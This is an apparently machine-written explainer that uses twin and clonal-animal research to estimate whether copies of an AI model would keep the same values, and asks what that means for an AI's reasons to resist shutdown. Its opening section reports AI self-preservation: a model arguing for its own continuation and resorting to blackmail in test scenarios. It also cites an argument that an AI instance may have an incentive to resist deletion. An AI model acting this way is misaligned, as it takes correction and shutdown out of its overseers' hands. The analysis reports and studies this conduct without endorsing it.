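# Identical twins and clonal animals as evidence on how far AI copies would keep the same values

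## Why does it matter whether copies keep the same values, and how is likeness measured?

For most purposes, an AI model is its weights, the numbers set during training, which a computer can duplicate exactly. An operator can run many copies of one model at once, each with different users, tasks and stored notes. Identical twins and clonal animals also start out as genetic copies and then lead separate lives, and researchers have spent more than a century measuring how far twins differ. Those measurements bear on whether anything an AI copy valued goes unprotected when an operator shuts it down and another copy carries on.

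Whether an AI has reason to keep itself running depends partly on whether its copy still shares its values, meaning what it treats as worth pursuing or protecting. An agent with a goal for the future usually has a reason to keep running, because it can then help to achieve that goal. The reason is much weaker when a copy with the same goal will do the same work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, includes "another system may take over" among the cases where continued operation may be of no use. This does not apply if the copy has come to want something else, because the agent can't then count on it to pursue the original goal.

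It is only part of the answer because an agent may also care about things its copies lack. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for people and AI systems, treats deletion as a loss that comes in degrees: once an instance has gathered enough history that no other copy holds, it may start to have a rational incentive to resist. Nor do existing models follow the argument neatly. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic ran, its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. But shared values did not remove the resistance. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 account of one scenario, in which the model read emails implying that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described a successor that shared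 its values. (That successor was a more capable system, though, and not a copy.)

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five openly available models to approve their own shutdown, with a substitute taking over the work. The models approved 47% of the time when the substitute was identical and 58% when it was unrelated, so by default they were no more willing to be replaced by an exact copy. Hao and Ho then trained versions of the models on plain statements about what "I" refers to. Versions that learned to identify with their preferences approved 84% of the time for an identical substitute and 13% for an unrelated one. For versions that learned to identify with the one running process, the figures were 11% and 5%. Sharing the model's values therefore mattered a lot when the model identified with those values, and very little when it identified with a single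 process. These were forced choices in a questionnaire, and a model that approves a shutdown there might still act differently in practice.

### Twins, clones and questionnaires

Identical twins grow from one fertilised egg. They share all their DNA except for rare mutations that arise in only one twin, as *Environment-by-PGS Interaction in the Classical Twin Design* explains. Fraternal twins grow from two eggs and share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, like other full siblings. Researchers compare the two groups because identical twins share more of their genes, while much else is alike, since both kinds of twins usually share a womb, a home and a birthday.

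Clonal animals are genetic copies of one another. Some fish and insects reproduce by cloning, and breeders get close to the same result by mating laboratory mice with their siblings for many generations. Researchers can raise many such animals in conditions far more uniform than any family home. But animals can't answer questions about their values, so studies of clones measure behaviour, and direct evidence about values has to come from people.

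Psychologists mostly measure people's values by asking them. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of the instruments in use, found that Shalom Schwartz's model of values was the most common. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. His original model has ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people someone often deals with), tradition, conformity and security.

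In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate 56 specific values, such as social justice, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In another, they read short portraits, such as one of someone who wants justice even for people she doesn't know, and mark how much each person described is like them. Some respondents call everything important, so researchers correct for each person's average answer. The corrected scores measure how important each value is to that person relative to the others.

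People's answers are fairly stable over time. When students filled in the portrait questionnaire twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.62 for benevolence among the Germans to 0.88 for security among the Israelis. The answers also match what people do to some extent. In a small Israeli comparison, economics and business students placed power much higher than humanities students did.

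Much of the twin evidence comes from questions about religion and politics. The answers are closer to what Schwartz calls attitudes, which concern particular objects or situations. He warns against inferring basic values from attitudes, since different values can lead to the same opinion. For example, twins who both oppose a tax may do so for unrelated reasons.

### What the identical-twin correlation contains

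Once many pairs of twins have answered, researchers calculate the twin correlation, which measures how closely one twin's score predicts the other's. A value of 1 means that the twins in each pair hold the same rank, and 0 means that they are no more alike than strangers.

To explain a correlation, geneticists divide the variance of a trait, which is a measure of how widely people's scores spread, into three parts. A is the part that goes with genetic differences. C is the shared (or "common") environment, whatever non-genetic influence makes people raised together more alike. E is the nonshared environment: everything that makes identical twins raised together differ, including chance and errors of measurement. As fractions of the total they add up to one:

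A + C + E = 1

Heritability is the first of these fractions. *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling* writes it as A divided by the sum of A, C and E.

The link to twins takes one more step. Treat each person's score as the sum of a genetic part, a shared-environment part and a nonshared part, and suppose that the three vary independently. Identical twins raised together have the same genetic part and the same shared part, while their nonshared parts have nothing to do with each other. Whatever the twins have in common must therefore come from the first two, and with the total variance set to 1 their correlation is

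r(identical) = A + C = 1 − E

Fraternal twins share all of C but only half of the genetic variance, so r(fraternal) = ½A + C. Subtracting this equation from the one for identical twins and doubling the result gives an estimate of heritability, A = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal)).

In the German twin study *Family SES amplifies genetic influences on organized activity involvement*, participation in organised activities correlated at 0.79 between identical twins and 0.68 between fraternal twins. These correlations give A (genetic influence) = 0.22, C (shared environment) = 0.57 and E (unshared environment and measurement error) = 0.21.

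Most disputes about twin research concern how to divide twins' likeness between A and C. One long-standing objection is that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins simply because they are identical. If such treatment accounted for 0.05 of the 0.79 here, A would drop by nearly half, from 0.22 to 0.12, and C would rise to 0.62. This would not change how alike the identical twins are. The researchers observed 0.79, and the three parts still add up to it (0.12 + 0.62 + 0.05).

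Other complications also distort the estimates of A and C without affecting the identical-twin correlation. Genes can act in combination, so that the effect of one depends on which others are present. Identical twins share all of these combinations and fraternal twins share far fewer, which makes the simple formula for A inaccurate and can even push the estimate of C below zero. But as *The relationship of school performance with self-control and grit* explains, the separate and combined effects of genes both count in full towards the resemblance of identical twins. Parents who chose partners like themselves make fraternal twins more genetically similar than usual, which inflates C at the expense of A but does not change the identical-twin correlation.

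For the question about copies, the correlation between twins matters more than heritability, because twins share a value they both learned at home as fully as one they inherited. The essay *Heritability* explains the difference with a thought experiment. If everyone in the world had the same DNA, people's eye colours would vary much less and their heights somewhat less, but they would speak as many native languages as they do now. The heritability of native language across the world is therefore zero. Yet identical twins who grow up in one home almost always have the same native language, so one could stand in for the other in a conversation that required it.

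An AI copy likewise inherits everything in the weights at the moment of copying, whatever its source. That may make it more like the original than a twin is. Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson have both written about copied minds and disagree about what to expect of them. The split between genes (A) and shared upbringing (C) does matter when twins grow up in different homes, because then only A makes them alike.

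### From a correlation to a difference

A correlation of 0.5 sounds like half-way to identical. In terms of how far apart two people's scores lie, it isn't.

Take two people whose scores correlate at r, in a population where scores have variance V. The variance of the difference between them is 2V(1 − r). For two strangers r is 0, so it is 2V. The typical size of a difference is the square root of its variance, and the ratio of the pair's difference to the strangers' is therefore √(1 − r). (This holds exactly for the root-mean-square difference, and for the plain average too if scores follow a bell curve.)

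| Correlation r | Difference, as a share of the difference between strangers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 10% |

Twins who correlate at 0.5 thus differ 71% as much as strangers do. At a correlation of 0.75 they differ half as much as strangers, and at 0.9 about a third as much. In Schwartz's Israeli student sample, for example, scores for power had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on the six-point portrait scale. Assuming a bell curve, two strangers from that group would differ by about 1.3 points on average, two people correlated at 0.5 by 0.9 points, and two correlated at 0.9 by 0.4.

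By the same conversion, retest correlations of 0.62 to 0.88 mean that the difference between a student's answers and their own answers a few weeks earlier was 35% to 62% of the difference between two strangers' answers. Few people's values change that much in a month, so a good part of the difference must be measurement error. We cannot expect twins to match each other on such a questionnaire better than people match themselves.

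"Strangers" here means other people in the same sample, who are often from the same country and about the same age. If the strangers came from a more varied population, the same twins would show a higher correlation, even though the differences within each pair had not changed.

### Values that everyone shares

Because a correlation measures how differences among the people in a sample are related, it is a poor measure of likeness when those people hardly differ. For example, nearly everyone has two arms, and most of the exceptions are due to accidents. The correlation between identical twins in their number of arms would therefore be close to zero, although almost every pair matches.

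Twins can have many values in common even when the twin correlation is low. If half the people in a sample rated honesty 5 and half rated it 6 on a scale from −1 to 7, and twins were no more likely than strangers to give the same rating, the twin correlation would be zero. But the twins in each pair would differ by only half a point on average, and all of them would think honesty matters a great deal.

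People share much of what they value, and twin correlations don't capture this shared part. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average ratings of the ten values in 13 nations, using representative or nearly representative samples. Benevolence ranked first and power last. Each nation's profile correlated at 0.92, on average, with the mean of the other nations, and the figure for schoolteachers in 56 nations was 0.90. Agreement was weaker among students in six African nations, who averaged 0.73, and the black African samples ranked conformity first. These profiles also average the ratings of a hundred people or more, which smooths out individual differences, so two strangers picked at random will agree less than two nations do.

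Correlations also don't reflect changes that affect everyone equally, such as every twin in a study coming to rate tradition one point higher with age. Two AI copies could likewise change in the same way, stay perfectly correlated, and both end up with values that the original did not have.

Questionnaires can also make people look more alike than they are. Schwartz's list of values includes benevolence, which he defines as concern for the people one is often in contact with. Twins who both rank it first get the same score, though each is thinking of her own children. Two copies of an AI would also get the same score if each cared most about its own user.

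## How alike are identical twins who grew up in different homes?

Identical twins who grow up in different homes are alike only because of their genes (A), provided that their families are no more alike than two families picked at random. Researchers can estimate how much a shared home adds to twins' similarity by comparing pairs raised together with pairs raised apart. Twins raised apart are also a closer parallel than twins raised together to AI copies that work for different people.

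Identical twins who grew up apart are hard to find. Between 1937 and 1965, researchers published studies of 75 such pairs (19 in the United States, 44 in Britain and 12 in Denmark), with more than 500 pages of case histories, according to Mad in America (2020). Scholars stopped relying on another set of results, from the British psychologist Cyril Burt, in the late 1970s because they suspected fraud. The best-known study is the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which the psychologist Thomas Bouchard began in 1979. It ran for 20 years and included 137 pairs, 81 of them identical, according to *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (2017) by Nancy Segal, who worked on the study for nine years.

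### The Minnesota results

Bouchard and four colleagues published their main results in *Science* as *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990). By then they had 56 sets of identical twins. On average, the twins had spent 5 months together before they were separated and 30 years apart before they met again. They were about 41 when they came to Minnesota for a week of tests that took about 50 hours.

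The psychologist Jay Joseph, a long-standing critic of twin research, reprints the main correlations in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 "Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart" IQ Study* (2022). The right-hand columns below convert them into the typical difference between twins as a share of the typical difference between strangers.

| Measure | Correlation, raised apart | Correlation, raised together | Difference, raised apart | Difference, raised together |
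|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 71% | 71% |
| Personality (California Psychological Inventory) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 72% | 71% |
| Interests (Strong-Campbell Interest Inventory) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 78% | 72% |
| Religiosity | 0.49 | 0.51 | 71% | 70% |
| Traditionalism | 0.53 | 0.50 | 69% | 71% |
| IQ (Wechsler, full scale) | 0.69 | 0.88 | 56% | 35% |
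| IQ (Raven and Mill-Hill) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 47% | 49% |

Growing up in separate homes added almost nothing to the personality differences between identical twins. Twins who had shared a home throughout childhood differed 71% as much as strangers, and so did twins who had barely shared one. Religiosity and traditionalism (a scale about conventional morals and respect for authority) showed the same pattern. Interests differed a little more between twins raised apart than between twins raised together.

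The figures match so closely partly by luck. With about 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.53 on a single scale has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the home.

On the Wechsler IQ test, twins raised apart differed much more than twins raised together, but on the combined Raven and Mill-Hill IQ test they did not. Other evidence suggests that the home has only a small effect on adults. *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development* reports that the shared environment's influence on cognitive abilities falls to near zero by early adulthood, though about 30% of the variance in years of schooling is still associated with it.

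### Religion and authority

Waller and colleagues (1990), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values*, looked at religion in more detail. They gave 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs from the Minnesota study five measures covering religious values, fundamentalism, and interest in religion as a pastime or an occupation. They also had results on two of the measures from more than 800 pairs raised together. Genes accounted for about half of the variance in each measure. If so, identical twins raised apart should correlate at about 0.5, close to the 0.49 for religiosity in the table.

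The religious values scale came from an older questionnaire, the Study of Values, which many of the Minnesota twins found confusing because it assumed a college education. For a later study, *Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness* (1999), Bouchard, McGue and colleagues chose a simpler questionnaire. It separates intrinsic religiousness, where people live by their religion, from extrinsic religiousness, where they use it for some other purpose. One intrinsic item reads "I try hard to live all my life according to my religious beliefs", while an extrinsic one is about going to a place of worship to make friends.

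The 35 identical pairs were less alike on this questionnaire, with correlations of 0.37 for intrinsic religiousness and 0.24 for extrinsic, so they differed 79% and 87% as much as strangers did. The 95% range for the intrinsic correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.63, and the range for the extrinsic one includes zero. Measurement error explains part of the difference between twins, especially on the extrinsic scale, whose items aren't very consistent with one another. Dividing each correlation by the scale's internal consistency, a common correction, raises the correlations to about 0.42 and 0.36.

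The 37 fraternal pairs correlated at 0.20 for intrinsic religiousness, about half the correlation for identical twins, as a genetic explanation predicts. For extrinsic religiousness they correlated at 0.38, which was higher than for identical twins and contradicts that prediction. A statistical model still gave heritabilities of 0.43 for intrinsic and 0.39 for extrinsic religiousness, but Bouchard and colleagues called the genetic finding for extrinsic religiousness "tentative at best".

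The scores also don't fully show whether twins value the same things, because the researchers reworded the items to suit any faith. One item mentions the Bible, the Koran and the Torah together. A Catholic twin and a Jewish twin could be equally devout and get the same score while devoting their lives to different religions. Neither could count on the other to carry on their church or synagogue.

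The closest evidence on politics concerns right-wing authoritarianism, a set of attitudes that combines obedience to established authority with hostility to people who defy convention. The traditionalism scale measures something similar, and the two correlate at 0.71. In *Authoritarianism revisited*, McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues (1999) compared 39 identical and 38 fraternal pairs raised apart with more than 850 pairs raised together. They attributed about 50% of the variation in authoritarianism to genes and 35% to nonshared environment.

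Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.65 between identical twins raised together. The correlation for twins raised apart depends on the source of the remaining 15%, which McCourt and colleagues could not determine. If it comes from the shared home, separated twins would correlate at about 0.50. But it could instead result from parents choosing partners with similar attitudes, which inflates estimates of C. Separated twins would then still correlate at about 0.65.

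Adoption gives another way to separate the home's influence from that of genes. If devout homes produce devout adults, either could be responsible when parents raise their own children, but adoptive parents provide only the home. Among Minnesota participants raised by biological relatives, the religious emphasis of the home correlated at 0.53 with intrinsic religiousness in adulthood. Among those raised by unrelated families, the correlation was only 0.10. McCourt and colleagues found that measures of the home likewise predicted authoritarianism in people raised by biological relatives but not in adoptees.

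One conflicting result comes from Bob Altemeyer, the psychologist who devised the authoritarianism scale. He found a correlation of 0.55 between the scores of 75 adoptive parents and their children, higher than the correlation for biological parents. Bouchard and colleagues wanted the result repeated with older offspring, because family members' attitudes grow less alike once the children leave home.

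### Were the twins really apart?

Many "separated" twins knew each other. Of the 75 pairs in the three early studies, Joseph counts 25 that stayed together for at least their first year and 56 that had contact while growing up. In 42 pairs, at least one twin went to live with a member of the family. Seventeen pairs lived together again for a year or more, or grew up next door to each other. By the time of the 1990 paper, the Minnesota twins had spent an average of about two years in contact, and one pair had spent 1,233 weeks, or nearly 24 years.

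If contact makes twins more alike, pairs who had more contact should differ less. Bouchard and colleagues tested this for religiousness, using time together before separation, total contact and time apart. Among identical pairs, none of these measures correlated more strongly than 0.15 with the difference between twins. Fraternal pairs with more contact did differ less in extrinsic religiousness, but the researchers attributed this to chance. With 35 identical pairs, a correlation had to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

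*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Bouchard, 2023), a reply to Joseph, re-examines the early studies of IQ in twins raised apart. One critic had shown that IQ scores correlated at 0.75 for twins raised by relatives and 0.56 for other twins, which suggested that similar families had made the twins alike. Bouchard repeated the comparison with a second IQ test that the same researchers had used, and found correlations of 0.66 for twins raised by relatives and 0.77 for the others. Another critic had sorted the twins by how completely they were separated. The correlation was 0.76 for the most separated group and 0.75 for all the twins. These results make it unlikely that contact between twins explains much of their similarity in IQ.

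Adoption agencies and relatives may also have chosen similar homes for the two twins. This matters only if the feature that the homes share also affects the trait. Suppose a feature correlates at p between the two homes, and at b with the trait in the people who grew up there. It then adds p × b² to the twin correlation. The religious emphasis of the twins' two homes correlated at 0.32, and among adoptees it correlated at 0.10 with intrinsic religiousness, so similar homes would account for

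0.32 × 0.10² ≈ 0.003

of the observed 0.37. Even with the much higher figure of 0.53, from people raised by biological relatives, the contribution would be only 0.09. The calculation relies on participants' own accounts of their childhood homes, and it covers one feature of those homes. The 1990 paper made similar checks for IQ with nine features, including the families' social and economic status, and Bouchard reports that they did not explain the twins' likeness.

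Joseph also lists influences that twins share even if they never meet, such as their sex, their looks and the period and culture they grow up in. Such an influence raises a twin correlation only if it varies from pair to pair, as age and sex do. The researchers corrected for both. As for looks, Bouchard cites a study of unrelated lookalikes that found no meaningful link between looking alike and having similar personalities.

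Shared nationality is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the twins' similarity. About 45% of the Minnesota pairs came from the United States and 32% from England. If Americans are more religious than the English, two American twins raised apart will tend to have similar religiousness scores for a reason other than their genes. Bouchard replies that growing up in different countries would make twins differ. That is true of pairs who did, but it doesn't answer the objection for pairs who grew up in the same country.

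The mathematician David Bessis, in the essay *Twins reared apart do not exist*, adds that the twins shared a womb, their first months and often the family crisis that led to their separation. Bouchard replies that conditions in the womb mostly make identical twins less alike. Bessis's objection is about whether the likeness is due to genes. That question matters less for a comparison with AI copies.

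### The missing fraternal twins

Most of the Minnesota twins volunteered after seeing appeals or stories in the media. If twins who look and behave alike are more likely to find each other and come forward, the sample will overstate how similar separated twins are. To guard against this, Bouchard planned from the start to use fraternal twins raised apart as a control group. They had gone through similar adoptions and recruitment, so if those explained why the identical twins were alike, the fraternal twins should be about as alike.

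Yet the 1990 paper reported no results for the fraternal twins. Bouchard and colleagues said they were short of space and had only 30 fraternal sets. Joseph finds this unconvincing because the same group published results on religion that year from 31 fraternal pairs. He argues that the researchers left out results that would have undermined their claim that about 70% of the variance in IQ is genetic.

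Figures from nearly the full sample came out much later. On the Wechsler test, scores correlated at 0.62 for 74 identical pairs and 0.50 for 52 fraternal pairs. On the Raven test, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.42. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Joseph concludes that the study found no evidence of genetic influence on IQ. In a follow-up, *The 1990 "Minnesota Study of Twins Reared-Apart" IQ Study* (2023), he asks whether the 1990 paper is "ripe for retraction".

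Joseph is right that the omission mattered, but his conclusion goes too far. With samples of this size, and identical twins at 0.62, the fraternal correlation would have had to fall below about 0.40 for the difference to be statistically significant. A study that small can easily miss a real effect of genes. Still, the fraternal correlation was higher than it should have been if genes alone made separated twins alike and their effects simply added up, which would have put it at about half of 0.62, or 0.31. Doubling the difference between the two observed correlations gives a heritability of only 0.24, with a wide margin of error.

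Part of the reason may be that the fraternal twins spent longer together before they were separated. *Genetic and environmental influences on special mental abilities*, another paper from the Minnesota study, gives an average age at separation of 1.1 years for fraternal pairs and 0.3 years for identical ones. The fraternal correlation would also be higher if the twins' parents were similar to each other in ability.

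Bouchard replies that the 1990 paper was meant to repeat earlier studies of identical twins, and that the team stated openly in it that they were also studying fraternal pairs. He points to a 1992 Swedish study that included both kinds of twins, raised apart and together. It estimated the heritability of general ability at 0.81 and found no effect of age at separation on how alike twins were. The study is a useful check because a different team did it in a different country, although, according to Mad in America, the Swedish researchers counted twins as reared apart if they had separated by age 11.

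Outsiders can't determine how separated the Minnesota twins were, because the team did not publish case histories and refused critics access to the raw data. Bouchard says the twins were promised confidentiality and that some are still easy to identify. One pair in the 1937 study sued the researchers for revealing their IQ scores.

The argument over fraternal twins is about heritability and doesn't change the identical-twin correlation. Selective volunteering is the bigger threat to that correlation, because it could have made the twins studied more alike than separated twins usually are. The researchers did include the fraternal pairs in their published analyses of religion and authoritarianism.

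### How different were the homes?

James Shields, who ran the British study, warned in 1958 that the families who raised most of his twins did not differ much socially. He thought it would be unwise to expect genetic influences to show up as clearly in twins whose surroundings were "radically different". Bessis quotes this warning as a reason to interpret such studies cautiously.

Bouchard reports that the homes of the Minnesota adoptees generally varied more on 21 features of family life than the homes of a comparison group who had not been adopted, mostly the twins' spouses. So the adoptive homes were probably not unusually uniform. But most of the twins came from the United States and England, and a spouse usually comes from much the same society, so the comparison can't show how alike twins would be if one grew up in an English town and the other in a society with a different religion,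 family structure and form of government.

Larger differences in upbringing may make identical twins less alike, at least in IQ. In a 2025 reanalysis, Horvath and Fabricant sorted 87 pairs of identical twins by how much the twins' schooling had differed. According to ScienceAlert's *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals*, the gap in IQ grew with the gap in education, and twins with very different schooling were roughly 15 points apart. On a test with the usual standard deviation of 15, two strangers differ by about 17 points on average, while twins correlated at 0.69 would differ by about 9.

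The group with very different schooling had only ten pairs, so the 15-point figure could be quite inaccurate. Schooling may not be the whole cause either, since a childhood illness could both lower one twin's score and cut short their education. Still, some individual pairs also had large gaps. In the 1937 study, a twin called Gladys had an IQ of 92 and her sister Helen had 116. Bouchard, writing before the Minnesota study began, attributed this to Gladys's less favourable environment. The 1990 paper includes a pair who were 29 points apart.

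Schooling may affect values quite differently from IQ. But the finding that twins raised apart are nearly as alike as twins raised together comes from families that differed in ordinary ways, mostly in two rich English-speaking countries. AI copies can face sharper contrasts, as when one operator tells a copy to protect a company's secrets and another tells a second copy to expose them.

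## How alike are the values of identical twins who grew up together, and does the likeness fade with age?

On questionnaires about basic values, identical twins who grew up together typically differ about 80% as much as strangers do. They are much more alike in religion and in attitudes to authority. The best evidence on whether twins grow apart with age also comes from studies of these two subjects.

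### Schwartz's circle

*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) describes how Schwartz's ten values form a circle. People who care a lot about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, as with conformity and security. Values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, conflict because pursuing one usually gets in the way of the other.

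Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), which means putting other people's welfare first, to self-enhancement (power and achievement), which means putting one's own success and status first. The other runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (conformity, tradition and security). Hedonism shares features with both openness to change and self-enhancement.

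Twins who differ on one of these dimensions can disagree about practical decisions. Suppose identical twins inherit a farm. If one leans towards conservation and the other towards openness to change, the first may want to run the farm as their parents did, while the second wants to sell it and travel.

Children organise their values much as adults do. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, asked 348 Israeli seven-year-olds to sort 20 cartoons, with captions such as "to help others" and "to be rich and powerful", by importance. Their answers formed nearly the same circular pattern as adults' answers.

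The twins did the task separately, with different experimenters. Among the 62 identical pairs, the correlations were 0.45 for self-enhancement, 0.37 for conservation, 0.31 for self-transcendence and 0.19 for openness to change. So at age seven, identical twins already differed from each other 74% to 90% as much as strangers do, depending on the value. Fraternal twins were just as alike in openness to change (0.20), so genes seemed to play no part in it at that age.

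### Basic values

In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all published twin studies of values. In most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and nonshared environment contributed to every value. If shared environment had no influence, identical twins would differ 87% as much as two strangers at the lowest of those heritabilities and 38% as much at the highest. But the range leaves out estimates too low to be statistically significant, so it makes genes look more important than the full set of results would.

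One of the lower sets of estimates comes from a study in Australia by Schermer's group, in which 690 twins aged 18 to 33, including 133 complete identical pairs, filled in the portrait questionnaire. The study estimated heritability at 10.8% to 38% for nine of Schwartz's values and found no genetic influence on achievement, as summarised in the later paper *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality* (Schermer, Vernon and colleagues, 2011).

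Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath gave a shortened version of the same questionnaire to 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, of whom 138 pairs were identical. The study also included the twins' parents. The shortened version left out tradition and universalism to reduce the burden on the children. The table compares the identical twins in the two studies, after adjustment for age and sex, and converts each correlation into the difference between twins as a share of the difference between strangers.

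| Value | Correlation, German children | Difference | Correlation, Australian adults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.45 | 74% | 0.33 | 82% |
| Universalism | – | – | 0.35 | 81% |
| Conformity | 0.39 | 78% | 0.44 | 75% |
| Tradition | – | – | 0.52 | 69% |
| Security | 0.19 | 90% | 0.32 | 82% |
| Power | 0.40 | 77% | 0.25 | 87% |
| Achievement | 0.47 | 73% | 0.10 | 95% |
| Hedonism | 0.26 | 86% | 0.23 | 88% |
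| Stimulation | 0.26 | 86% | 0.20 | 89% |
| Self-direction | 0.37 | 79% | 0.29 | 84% |

The correlations average 0.35 for the children and 0.30 for the adults, so identical twins differed 81% and 83% as much as strangers.

For achievement, the gap between 0.47 and 0.10 is too wide to be chance. Age doesn't seem to explain it either, because Schermer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 for achievement among Canadians with an average age of about 24. Correlations for their 93 identical pairs averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.37 for enjoyment to 0.68 for prosocial values. Their participants ranked two lists of 18 values, so they could not rate everything highly. The German researchers corrected for that tendency, whereas the Australian team used plain averages. The method may therefore affect the results as much as the twins' age does.

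Measurement error explains some of the difference between twins. Kandler and colleagues corrected for it based on how consistently the children's answers agreed across the items on each scale, which lowered their average estimate of E (nonshared environment) from 0.65 to 0.50. The typical difference between identical twins is √E times the typical difference between strangers, so twins differed 71% as much as strangers on average. The figure was 56% for self-direction and 88% for security. E was still the largest source of differences among the children, ahead of genes at 0.37.

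Such corrections for measurement error are rough. On the Australian tradition scale, the items had an internal consistency of only 0.51. Dividing the twin correlation of 0.52 by that figure gives 1.02, but a correlation can't exceed 1. A short scale on a broad subject can have loosely related items and still measure something stable, in which case the correction overstates how alike the twins are.

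The German parents' answers help separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes. Parents and children were much less alike than identical twins, with most correlations between 0.05 and 0.20. Apart from the genes they passed on, parents accounted for about 1% of the variance in their children's values on average. Another 7% came from influences the twins shared with each other but not with their parents, which may include friends. Most of the likeness between identical twins in this study was therefore genetic.

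The correlations also leave out much of what the children had in common. On the six-point scale, the average child rated benevolence about 2.4 points above power. Assuming a bell curve, identical twins differed by about 0.6 points on benevolence and 0.9 on power. So in most pairs, both twins would have rated helping people well above being in charge, and they differed mainly in how far above.

Knafo and Spinath (2011), in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability was 0.34 for openness against conservation and 0.49 for self-transcendence against self-enhancement. Nonshared environment and error accounted for the rest. Identical twins would then differ 81% as much as strangers on the first dimension and 71% as much on the second. The two German studies share an author and used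 the same questionnaire on children of the same ages, so their samples may overlap, and their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be.

Knafo and Spinath also looked at children whose values were unusual for their sex. Among girls who cared unusually little about self-transcendence, genes accounted for 76% of the gap between them and the average girl, so an identical twin of such a girl would typically be at least three-quarters as far from the average. Among boys who cared unusually strongly about self-transcendence, genes had no influence and shared environment had only a small one (0.10), so an identical twin would be only about a tenth as far from the average. Whether a twin shares someone's unusual values may depend a lot on which values they are.

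Identical twins are alike to a similar degree in their moral principles. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes a study of Australian twins' utilitarian views. Heritability was 58% for impartial beneficence (caring equally about everyone's well-being) and 42% for willingness to harm some people to help more people. Growing up in the same home had little effect. These figures imply that identical twins differ about 65% as much as strangers on impartial beneficence and 76% as much on willingness to harm.

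### Religion from 14 to 25

Unlike these studies, *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood* (Koenig, McGue and Iacono, 2008) tracked the religiousness of the same twins over time. It surveyed one group of female twins born in Minnesota at ages 14 and 18 and another at 20 and 25, with roughly 140 to 160 identical pairs at each age. The twins answered nine questions about topics such as prayer, attendance at services, and the importance of religion in daily life.

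| Age | Correlation, identical | Correlation, fraternal | Difference, identical | Difference, fraternal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 50% | 49% |
| 18 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 47% | 56% |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 49% | 64% |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 50% | 78% |

Identical twins were as alike in religion at 25 as at 14, while fraternal twins became steadily less alike. At 14, both kinds of twins were alike mainly because they shared a home. Genes explained an estimated 2% of the variation in religion at that age, and shared environment explained 74%. By 25, the estimates were 46% for genes and 30% for shared environment. The total was 76% at both ages, so for identical twins the growing influence of genes made up for the weakening influence of the home.

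The women became less religious on average between 14 and 18, and their scores at the two ages correlated at only 0.70. Identical twins stayed alike because they tended to change together. But the spread of scores grew a little, so the typical difference between identical twins rose from about 3.9 points at 14 to 4.3 at 25, on a scale from 0 to 32.

Nearly all the participants were white and most were Christian, and the comparison between ages 18 and 20 involves different people. But other evidence also suggests that any loss of likeness is small. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a longitudinal study of religious values in which heritability rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood, while the influence of shared environment fell from 44% to 37%. Adding heritability and shared environment at each age gives a correlation between identical twins of about 0.73 in adolescence and 0.78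 in young adulthood.

A 2005 study from the Minnesota group found a small decline in likeness. Adults reported how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Identical twins correlated at 0.69 for recalled religiousness and 0.62 for current religiousness, so the difference between twins rose from 56% to 62% of that between strangers. For fraternal twins the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Recalled scores are a weak guide, though, because people who have lost their faith may play down how devout they once were, and twins may both rely on the same family stories.

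Identical twins may drift apart more in traditionalism, a scale that measures conventional morals and respect for authority. Koenig and colleagues cite longitudinal studies covering ages 17 to 25 and 20 to 30, in which genes were the main cause of stability and nonshared environment was the main cause of change. When one twin became more or less traditional, the other often did not change in the same way.

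### Politics before and after leaving home

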